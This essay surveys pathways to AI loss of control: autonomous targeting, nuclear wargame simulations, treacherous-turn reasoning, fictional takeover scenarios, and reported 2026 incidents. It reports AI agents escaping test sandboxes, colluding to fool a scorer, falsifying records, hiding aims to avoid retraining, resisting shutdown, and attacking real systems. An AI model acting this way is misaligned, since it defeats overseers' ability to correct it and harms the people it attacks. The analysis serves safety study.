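Palantir's software can shorten the step between approving a target and attacking it. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes trials in which a soldier approved a target and passed it on by phone or tablet. In an example from a Palantir representative, the software sends the target to an aircraft's computer and the pilot only has to release the missile. The company's British defence lead said that a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt to whatever level of automation a military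 wants, within the law. The pilot could still refuse, but might know little about why the target was chosen.

Less is known about China. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that could carry out support tasks by itself using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also found patents and purchasing documents for robot dogs and drone swarms. This evidence shows that China wants more autonomous weapons, but not how much authority its commanders would give them in a war.

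### Rules and plans in Washington

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them.

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human input. A drone that follows the truck its operator picked is therefore only semi-autonomous. The same drone would be autonomous if it could choose between three trucks, and a software update might be enough to give it that ability. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating these definitions, because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons"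 means.

Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical code, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

US political leaders are pushing for faster adoption. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

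The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone projects together under a four-star officer. Despite the name, nothing published suggests that AI would run it. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo dated 30 November that sets the timetable, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

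The command matters mainly because it is meant to speed up military buying, which Steckler argues is too slow to supply the machines a hostile AI would need. If it succeeds, far more of the American arsenal will consist of drones that could operate without crews, however much authority their software has at first.

### Can AI companies set limits?

Anthropic doesn't allow the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon objected to these limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a defence official's account of a meeting about whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said the answer from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, amounted to telling the Pentagon to call the company. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

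The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. By June, a judge in California had blocked the Pentagon's attempt to cut ties, while an appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the blacklisting. Meanwhile, Claude had helped plan the opening strikes on Iran. The Pentagon also recruited OpenAI, and a government legal brief shows it using Elon Musk's model Grok in Maven, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

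The dispute shows that a government resisted outside limits on what it may delegate, but not that it has let an AI system decide when to fire. The strike on Minab didn't violate Anthropic's limits as Amodei understood them, so those limits wouldn't have prevented it.

### Nuclear weapons and simulated crises

Governments have been more willing to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to check compliance, and it didn't cover the warning systems that would inform the decision. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer warning of five incoming American missiles. A leader with only a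 few minutes to decide might find it much harder to dismiss a warning from a very reliable computer.

No government is known to have put a language model in command of its forces, so researchers have used simulations to study how models behave in such roles. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing among 27 kinds of action that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the simulation began without a conflict.

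Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and separately chose its actual move, so it could bluff. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a test without a deadline would have made it look safer than it was.

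An obvious objection is that nobody really dies in these games. A model may treat the crisis as fiction, and its training text includes many thrillers and strategy books in which someone launches a missile. Designers also influence the result, because a game about a nuclear crisis offers many chances to use nuclear weapons.

Max Lamparth and colleagues partly addressed this problem in 2024 by giving national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with nothing real at stake for either group. Their overall responses were similar, but the models could be more aggressive and were strongly affected by small changes to the scenario. The results don't show what either group would do in a real war.

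These experiments are poor evidence about the chance that AI will start a nuclear war. They are more relevant to officers who ask a model for options, because a model's tendency to escalate could affect its advice long before anyone gave it authority to act.

### What secrecy hides

Gaps in the public record make all of this harder to judge. By 26 November, the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings on Minab. Members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and a Senate committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel money until he released them, according to Amnesty International USA. Most of what is known about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials, who may have reasons to blame the software or to protect it.

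Sometimes the military itself may not know whether a strike used AI. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A Central Command official said AI had helped to identify targets that night. A spokesperson asked about al-Rawi's death first told Airwars that there was no sign of AI in the targeting process, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike had used it. Maven's role in the 2019 attack near Baghdadi's compound became public only this year.

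Secrecy probably skews the public record in two ways. Journalists investigate strikes that kill civilians, so cases where AI helped an officer avoid a school rarely come to light. The most autonomous weapons are also likely to be among the most secret, so the record may understate how much authority machines have. The most useful figures would be how long reviewers spend on each target and how often they reject one that Maven suggests, but neither is public for the war on Iran. A rejection rate of one in five would suggest that reviewers were exercising judgment, while one in 5,000 would mean either that Maven was remarkably accurate or that reviewers had stopped judging.

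### How close is this to the scenarios?

The public record shows armed forces delegating far less to AI than they do in AI 2027. In that scenario, commanders take humans out of the loop in 2028, and a misaligned system gains control of armies that people can no longer defeat. In reality, AI routinely analyses intelligence and nominates targets, but its authority to fire is mostly limited to defending a small area or finishing an attack that a person started. People still command operations, although AI now drafts some of their plans. There is no public evidence of an AI system keeping control of weapons after people tried to take it back.

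Secret programmes, such as an undisclosed drone squadron, might narrow this gap. Closing it would take an enormous programme, such as an army made mostly of robots, which would be hard to hide.

The United States could also still do without Maven. If generals stopped trusting it, they could plan fewer strikes and have people check each one. Against Iran, this would have done little harm beyond slowing them down. That could change if the army came to rely on teams of 20 and stopped training the other 1,980 people who once did the work. Against an enemy with a similar system, commanders might also feel unable to slow down, even if they knew their officers were approving targets they hadn't had time to understand.

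## Could control be lost inside an AI company first?

An AI company can lose control of a system before any army or ministry has bought it. Companies test new models and use them for their own research before selling them, and some models never go on sale. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), only the company's own staff were using its most capable model in July 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the public to fall further behind, because AI's strongest skill is becoming AI research, which outsiders rarely see. In AI 2027, OpenBrain cites a model's dangerous skill at research as a reason not to tell the public about the model.

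On this pathway, the first people to depend on a misaligned system are its developers. The system might copy itself to outside computers, stay and gradually take over the company's work, or run unauthorized copies of itself on the company's own machines. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied this last danger with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls this a "rogue deployment".

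### Why a dangerous system might behave well

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how good test results could mislead even a careful company. In his scenario, clumsy early AI systems cause accidents and smarter ones cause fewer, so people come to believe that intelligence makes AI safer. Developers then build a much smarter system and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment. It cooperates and its results are excellent, so they let it out. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system that cooperated while it was weak turns on people because it is now too strong for them to stop.

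An AI system could turn against people without any change in its aims. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, explains that a weak system benefits from trading with people and appearing friendly, since they could otherwise shut it down or change its goals, while a strong one can resist them and take what it wants. Suppose a system values continued cooperation at 10, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It gains from attempting a takeover only if the chance of success is above 10%. A slight increase in its abilities that raises the chance from 9% to 11% would therefore lead it to attack, even though it had behaved just as an aligned system would until then.

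The argument for a treacherous turn can be tested, even though no record of good behaviour could refute it. If it is right, some of the many systems of middling ability that developers build should misjudge their chances and try to take control too early. Researchers can also look for hidden aims inside a model instead of relying on how it acts. If they kept finding neither early attempts nor hidden aims, the treacherous turn would become less plausible.

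### Two stories of escape

In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional company called Galvanic develops an AI called Sable. Sable has a long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on, as AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains. Galvanic has it work on hard mathematical problems using an enormous number of chips. While working, Sable concludes that it would get more of what it wants if Galvanic couldn't retrain it, and it hides this conclusion.

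Sable later copies itself to computers that Galvanic doesn't control. It acquires money and computing power, recruits human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that causes cancer. The survivors give AI more work and computers because it offers the best hope of treatment and can replace the workers who died. Sable then makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs people.

Sable needs computers, money, a laboratory and helpers from the outside world, but it doesn't need an army because the disease provides the force. The disease also makes people dependent on AI quickly, whereas in the gradual accounts this takes years.

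On the book's website, in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a decision made inside the company, Galvanic's choice to continue despite warning signs, "in a sense, the point of no return". By the stricter definition, that point comes later, because Galvanic could have changed its mind the next day. Even after Sable escaped, governments might have shut down the world's large data centres if they had known about it and agreed to act. The point of no return in the strict sense therefore seems to come during the pandemic.

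That interval exists partly because of how they chose to tell the story. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, also on the website, explains that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version. If Galvanic had simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, superintelligence might have followed almost immediately, leaving people no time to respond to an escape.

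Armies have a larger role in the story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025). A model called U3 secretly gains control of its developers' computers, sabotages their safety work and spreads copies of itself to rival countries. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases engineered diseases. Human recruits help it build up industry at hidden bases until it outpaces what is left of human governments. The few survivors end up confined in places that U3 manages.

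U3 uses armies that remain under human command. Generals and presidents choose to fight because they believe false information, so a rule that keeps humans in charge of weapons wouldn't prevent the war. A reliable way for the two sides to check each other's claims might prevent it.

Both stories also depend on a biological attack that succeeds while people still run hospitals and governments. Buterin's proposals for air filtering and early warning would therefore help more in these stories than in AI 2027, where the AI already controls the government when it attacks.

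### Would it leave or stay?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The more capable Agent-4 could presumably do so too, but it stays. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it has more to gain by keeping people's trust, because at OpenBrain it has a vast amount of computing power and the job of designing its successor. An escaped copy would have to find computers and hide, while OpenBrain built its next model knowing that something had gone wrong.

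The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* contains the best argument that an AI would escape rather than stay inside the company. Agent-4 stays in this ending too, but researchers catch it lying and the company shuts it down. A system that expected this would have little to lose by leaving, so escape should become more attractive as its developers become more suspicious.

Strong security at a data centre would help against Sable, but it would do little against a system that gains influence by doing its job well.

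### How much AI research does AI do?

The faster scenarios require AI that can do much of the work of improving AI. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research done by AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

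AI can account for most of an increase in progress without being responsible for most of the progress. Suppose progress has risen from 1 unit a month to 2, and AI accounts for 60% of the extra unit. Without AI, progress would be 1.4 units a month, so AI contributes 0.6 of the 2 units, or 30%.

Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of AI 2027, in which AI makes algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026. The comparison is rough, because METR's figure covers overall progress in AI abilities, not just algorithms. Outsiders also can't check the figure properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

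METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. Based on this, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. But he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Research has doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. A shortage could still come later, which would give outsiders more time to notice trouble inside a company.

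METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year.

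AI models do worse at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness is some protection against a secret takeover, because deceiving a company for months would require a lot of judgment, and the system would have no automatic score to practise against.

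### What happened during tests in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called the break-in the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes what she learned as one of the independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI intended about 1,200 agents to work separately, but they found ways to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board alone in less than a week.

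Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about an automated scorer so that they could fool it. Cotra had assumed that they wanted the answers to their test, but they already had a way to get those and believed the scorer would check how they had got them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Some also tried to falsify records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained misleading entries. Hugging Face was the first to discover the attack, using AI-assisted detection, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

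Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. Each time, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database through one of them.

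At first Anthropic thought the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that it wasn't a simulation, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped by itself after realising its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

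Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the test Christiano used as an example in Toronto. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

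OpenAI also knew about another case for months before the public did. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it to work together on tasks and impersonated one of its administrators.

### Recklessness or a bid for power?

A reckless system causes harm by pursuing a task regardless of the consequences, while a system that seeks power collects money, access or allies that would still be useful after the task was over. Both might break into the same database, so the difference shows mainly in what they do next.

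The Anthropic cases look like recklessness. In each, single copies of Claude were working on the exercise they had been given. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide evidence.

The OpenAI agents are harder to classify because they coordinated on a large scale and tampered with records, but they still seem to have been trying to get good results on a test. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, and her account describes no plan to take control of OpenAI.

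Her earlier essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, explains why the distinction might not last. It assumes, for the sake of discussion, that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions. A system trained to get high scores then has a reason to control whatever assigns them. A weak system might do this by tampering with software, while a very powerful one could take control away from the people who run the company. A system that at first aimed only to score well could therefore end up seeking power.

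None of these incidents looks like a treacherous turn, because a patient system would have little reason to expose itself by attacking a well-known company over a test result. The incidents are weak evidence about whether patient AI exists, though they are good evidence that careless AI does.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The improvement doesn't rule out a turn like the one in Bostrom's story, where accidents also become rarer beforehand. More alignment training is a simpler explanation for the improvement, and Anthropic found some evidence that it helps. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test is weaker evidence of how they would treat a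 real target.

Some observers think talk of escaping AI is misleading. Moody objects that calling agents "rogue" treats software like a person and hides other important issues. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thinks familiar security practices still decide the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* points out that neither company's incidents would have happened without prompting, questions whether the models escape on their own, and quotes an analyst who mocked Anthropic's disclosure as a boast.

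The point about containment is right for the Anthropic cases, which the company thinks would have been prevented by properly cutting the tests off from the internet. It is less reassuring about the OpenAI agents, which broke out of their environment. Loss of control inside an AI company would also start with a failure of containment. Marketing is a weak explanation for the OpenAI case, since outside investigators found it more serious than they had expected. Steckler accepts that such incidents are worrying but doubts they lead to a military takeover, because of the physical obstacles to seizing an army's weapons.

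### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic argued in its risk report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR published it without redactions.

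A second review, published in November, covered the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The main protection against losing control inside an AI company is the models' limited ability and judgment, which the companies are working to improve. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. Their judgment may improve more slowly, but once it improved enough, this protection would end even if no company chose to take a greater risk.

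Safeguards would have to improve at a similar pace. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but its pre-release tests had shown no sign that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck.

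## Does it matter whether one AI project leads or many compete?

A misaligned system inside one company is most dangerous if nobody else has an AI that could expose or stop it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The holder could be a company, a government or the AI itself.

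Whether a lead is decisive depends partly on takeoff speed, or how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Suppose two companies follow the same path a month apart. While progress is slow, customers may not notice the difference. But in the scenario AI 2027, AI improves algorithms 50 times as fast as people could alone in September 2027, so a month brings over four years of normal progress. At that pace, the second company's AI may be far less capable than the leader's.

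### Speed and the number of leaders

When a single company leads a fast takeoff, the scenario is short and has few settings. The company can keep its best AI for research, so most of the economy has hardly used the system by the time people lose control. The government gets involved early because such a company could threaten the state, and because officials have only one company to watch or take over. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a government has limited attention and only one president, so it can work more closely with each project if there are fewer.

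When many similar projects compete and takeoff is slow, AI companies depend more on their customers. They have to sell AI to pay for the next model, and a buyer they turn away can go to a rival. Other firms then have years to become dependent on AI, as in Critch's production web, before the state steps in.

Most of the main scenarios have either a fast takeoff with one leader or a slow takeoff with several leaders. The clearest exception is the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which takeoff is fast and the leader has close rivals.

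| | One clear leader | Several similar leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI 2027; Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable; Clymer's U3 | AI Futures Project's competing AIs; Critch's fast version |
| Slow takeoff | None of the main scenarios | Christiano's 2019 and 2021 stories; Critch's production web; gradual disempowerment; *AI 2040* |

The empty cell isn't surprising, because a slow takeoff gives rivals time to copy the leader's ideas or hire its staff. A lasting lead would need some other cause, such as a government merging its country's AI companies.

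AI 2027 describes a fast loss of control with one leading AI project, while "What failure looks like" describes a slow one with many competing projects. Some of their apparent disagreement about military and civilian pathways may therefore come from the difference in speed rather than the number of projects.

### The same year with close rivals

The competing-AIs scenario is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It keeps AI 2027's dates and makes two main changes: OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government reacts more competently and that AI is better at manipulating people.

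Rivalry first affects commercial releases. Some executives want more time to fix their models but lose the argument to colleagues who want revenue and investment. By June 2027, companies are selling agents that can do a large share of remote jobs, and unemployment jumps. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update software for its medication dispensers. Neuro-2 speeds up the software by removing a rarely needed safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. According to its records, Neuro-2 had identified the risk of overdoses but didn't tell the engineers.

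Protests follow. Congress requires companies to give the Department of Energy their leading models for testing and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain stays at 3%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's safety research to build Elara-3, which is mostly aligned.

The government therefore has an alternative when a memo warning about Agent-4 leaks in October. The president orders the two models to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but the White House decides that it is probably misaligned and has it shut down. By then NeuroMorph has merged into Elaris, and the government sells Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power.

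Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy allies itself with China's leading model, which is also misaligned, and later escapes to computers around the world. In November, Agent-4 publishes itself online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States is about to dominate everyone and offers to help them keep up.

Washington offers these countries a share of its computing power and access to Elara-3 if they accept inspections. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil, and begin using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and terrorists, which gives governments a reason to want its help with policing. As war seems more likely, many let it run targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles, and it hacks other governments' military software.

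On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States strikes back at Iran but goes no further. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they offer Elara-3 a bargain. They will leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, and the United States and its allies will get the other quarter. The White House agrees. The three AI systems design another, Consensus-1, to enforce both the secret bargain and a public arms-control treaty. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

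### What did the rivals change?

Early commercial release helps people in this scenario because it exposes a dangerous fault while they can still respond. In the gradual accounts, selling AI widely makes society depend on it, but here the whole crisis takes less than a year, so dependence has little time to build up. Whether civilian deployment helps or harms people could therefore depend on how fast the takeoff is.

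In this scenario, AI also gets weapons sooner than in AI 2027, and from different governments. In late 2027, countries with no leading AI of their own give it weapons because they fear the United States. This avoids one of Steckler's objections, because nobody has to build a robot army first. But his point about slow military adoption is a strong objection to this plot, because armies connect an escaped AI to their missiles within about a month of its first message.

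The failure begins in a lab, as in AI 2027. The point of no return probably comes in 2028 with the enforcement of a treaty, which governments accept partly because the AI systems already have weapons. While inspectors enforce the treaty, governments can still abandon it, at the risk of war. Abandoning it becomes much harder once most AI chips run a system that two misaligned AIs helped to design, and whose full purpose most governments don't know. People survive, but they probably don't keep control.

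The bargain is also oddly generous to the misaligned systems. They get three-quarters of the universe, though a 10% chance of winning all of it is worth only about a tenth. AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3, like the people it serves, prefers a small certain share to a gamble. Elara-3 also wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and this concern for people makes it easier to threaten.

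The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the two main changes, close rivals and Agent-4's resistance, happen together. The early release, the hospital deaths and Elara-3 come mostly from the close rivals. The escape and the host governments come mostly from Agent-4's resistance, which could also happen with a single leader. Separating the effects would take two more stories, one with only close rivals and one with only resistance. Max Harms's prediction that Agent-4 would copy itself out of OpenBrain's data centres is a sketch of the second story.

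The scenario's main author, who signs as Steven, openly acknowledges that much of it depended on personal choices. Elaris succeeds partly because Steven is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. The story gives little weight to the pressure on close rivals to neglect safety, because OpenBrain already uses only 3% of its computing power for alignment in AI 2027. Steven thought the treaty could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, but had it hold largely because that was easier to model.

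Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises his group runs. He also admitted that Agent-4 gives up too easily in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

A story can't show how the public would react to four deaths. One reader commented that such a change might take about 10,000 deaths. After the strike on the school in Minab, where AI's role is disputed, the American military responded in part by using more AI. Voters may care more about patients in their own hospitals than about a strike abroad, but Minab is still a reason to doubt that deaths linked to AI reliably lead to more caution.

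### Should everyone be allowed to catch up?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommended slowing the AI race first and then letting many more companies reach the front. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal called Plan A in 2029. They make AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the best. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to follow this recommendation. It expects that without a deal, the winner of the race would have only a small lead and would keep going anyway.

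According to an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, the main reason for wanting so many companies is to avoid a concentration of power, which would be a problem even if the AI were aligned. If only a few companies had the best AI, a handful of chief executives or a single president would command "giant armies of supergeniuses".

The plan has to stop anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could control the supply of new ones. They could find about 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would help them trace many of the rest. Companies would keep training models in data centres that both countries inspect, with a limit on the models' abilities that the two governments would raise together. A country that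 hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Plan A removes much of the reason to rush, because a company can't keep its discoveries to itself. But it also combines many leading projects with slow progress, the conditions in which a whole economy can come to depend on AI. In the scenario, AI takes most white-collar jobs in the 2030s, and the government pays people a dividend. Around 2040, once people are very sure that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. If people couldn't reverse that step, they would be deliberately passing a point of no return.

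*Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see what companies do with their chips but barely explains how governments would decide what to allow. This gap is serious because the plan gives those governments power over every leading AI company.

Without such a deal, the case against many competitors is stronger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if AI with expert skills in hacking and virology spreads widely, rogue groups will find it easier to cause a catastrophe. Some evidence of this already exists for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.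 Each attack cost about $1,000.

More competitors also make it more likely that at least one company builds an aligned system and that at least one builds a misaligned system. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of building an aligned system and a 70% chance of building a misaligned one, independently of the others. With three companies, the chance of at least one aligned system is about 66%, and the chance of at least one misaligned system is about 97%. Three companies are better than one only if one aligned system can protect people from the misaligned ones. Companies that train their systems in similar ways would tend to succeed or fail together, which would reduce the benefit of having more of them.

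The competing-AIs scenario gives reasons for both hope and worry about that protection. An aligned system can tell people the truth, and those who recognise this can give it more computing power, as the American government does for Elara-3. But a misaligned system can break laws, act without permission and concentrate on areas where attack is easier than defence.

Forethought considered whether Western governments should merge their AI companies' most advanced work into one project. Merging would end the race between those companies, but China might speed up in response. A single project would be easier to guard but a more tempting target for thieves. Separate companies have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. Forethought was very uncertain, but its best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power.

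Governments might end the competition in an emergency. In both the competing-AIs scenario and AI 2027's slowdown ending, the American government puts most of the country's AI computing power under one company once it is alarmed enough. A race with several leaders could therefore be down to one when the most dangerous systems arrive.

### How close is the race in late 2026?

The race among American companies is close. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, published a revised set of tests on 27 October. Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both rivals had models above 58 three weeks later, but Anthropic had released a better one too. By early December, Anthropic led with 65, and OpenAI and Google each had 62.

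First place also depends on the test. In October, six models, one of them Chinese, each led at least one of the nine tests in the index. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) described a separate benchmark of specialised work, on which OpenAI came first. The one-month gap between rivals in the competing-AIs scenario fits public models in late 2026 better than the six-month gap in AI 2027.

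The gap between American and Chinese models is harder to measure. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the smallest on record. Later that month, Artificial Analysis changed its tests, and the gap between the best model overall and the best Chinese model grew from 3 points to 12. By December, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), argues that the new tests are fairer because they include long independent tasks and hard scientific problems.

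Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the best of the open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December it was 93 days behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates vary with the skill and the kind of test:

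- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.
- In hacking, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the private ones are probably the better guide.

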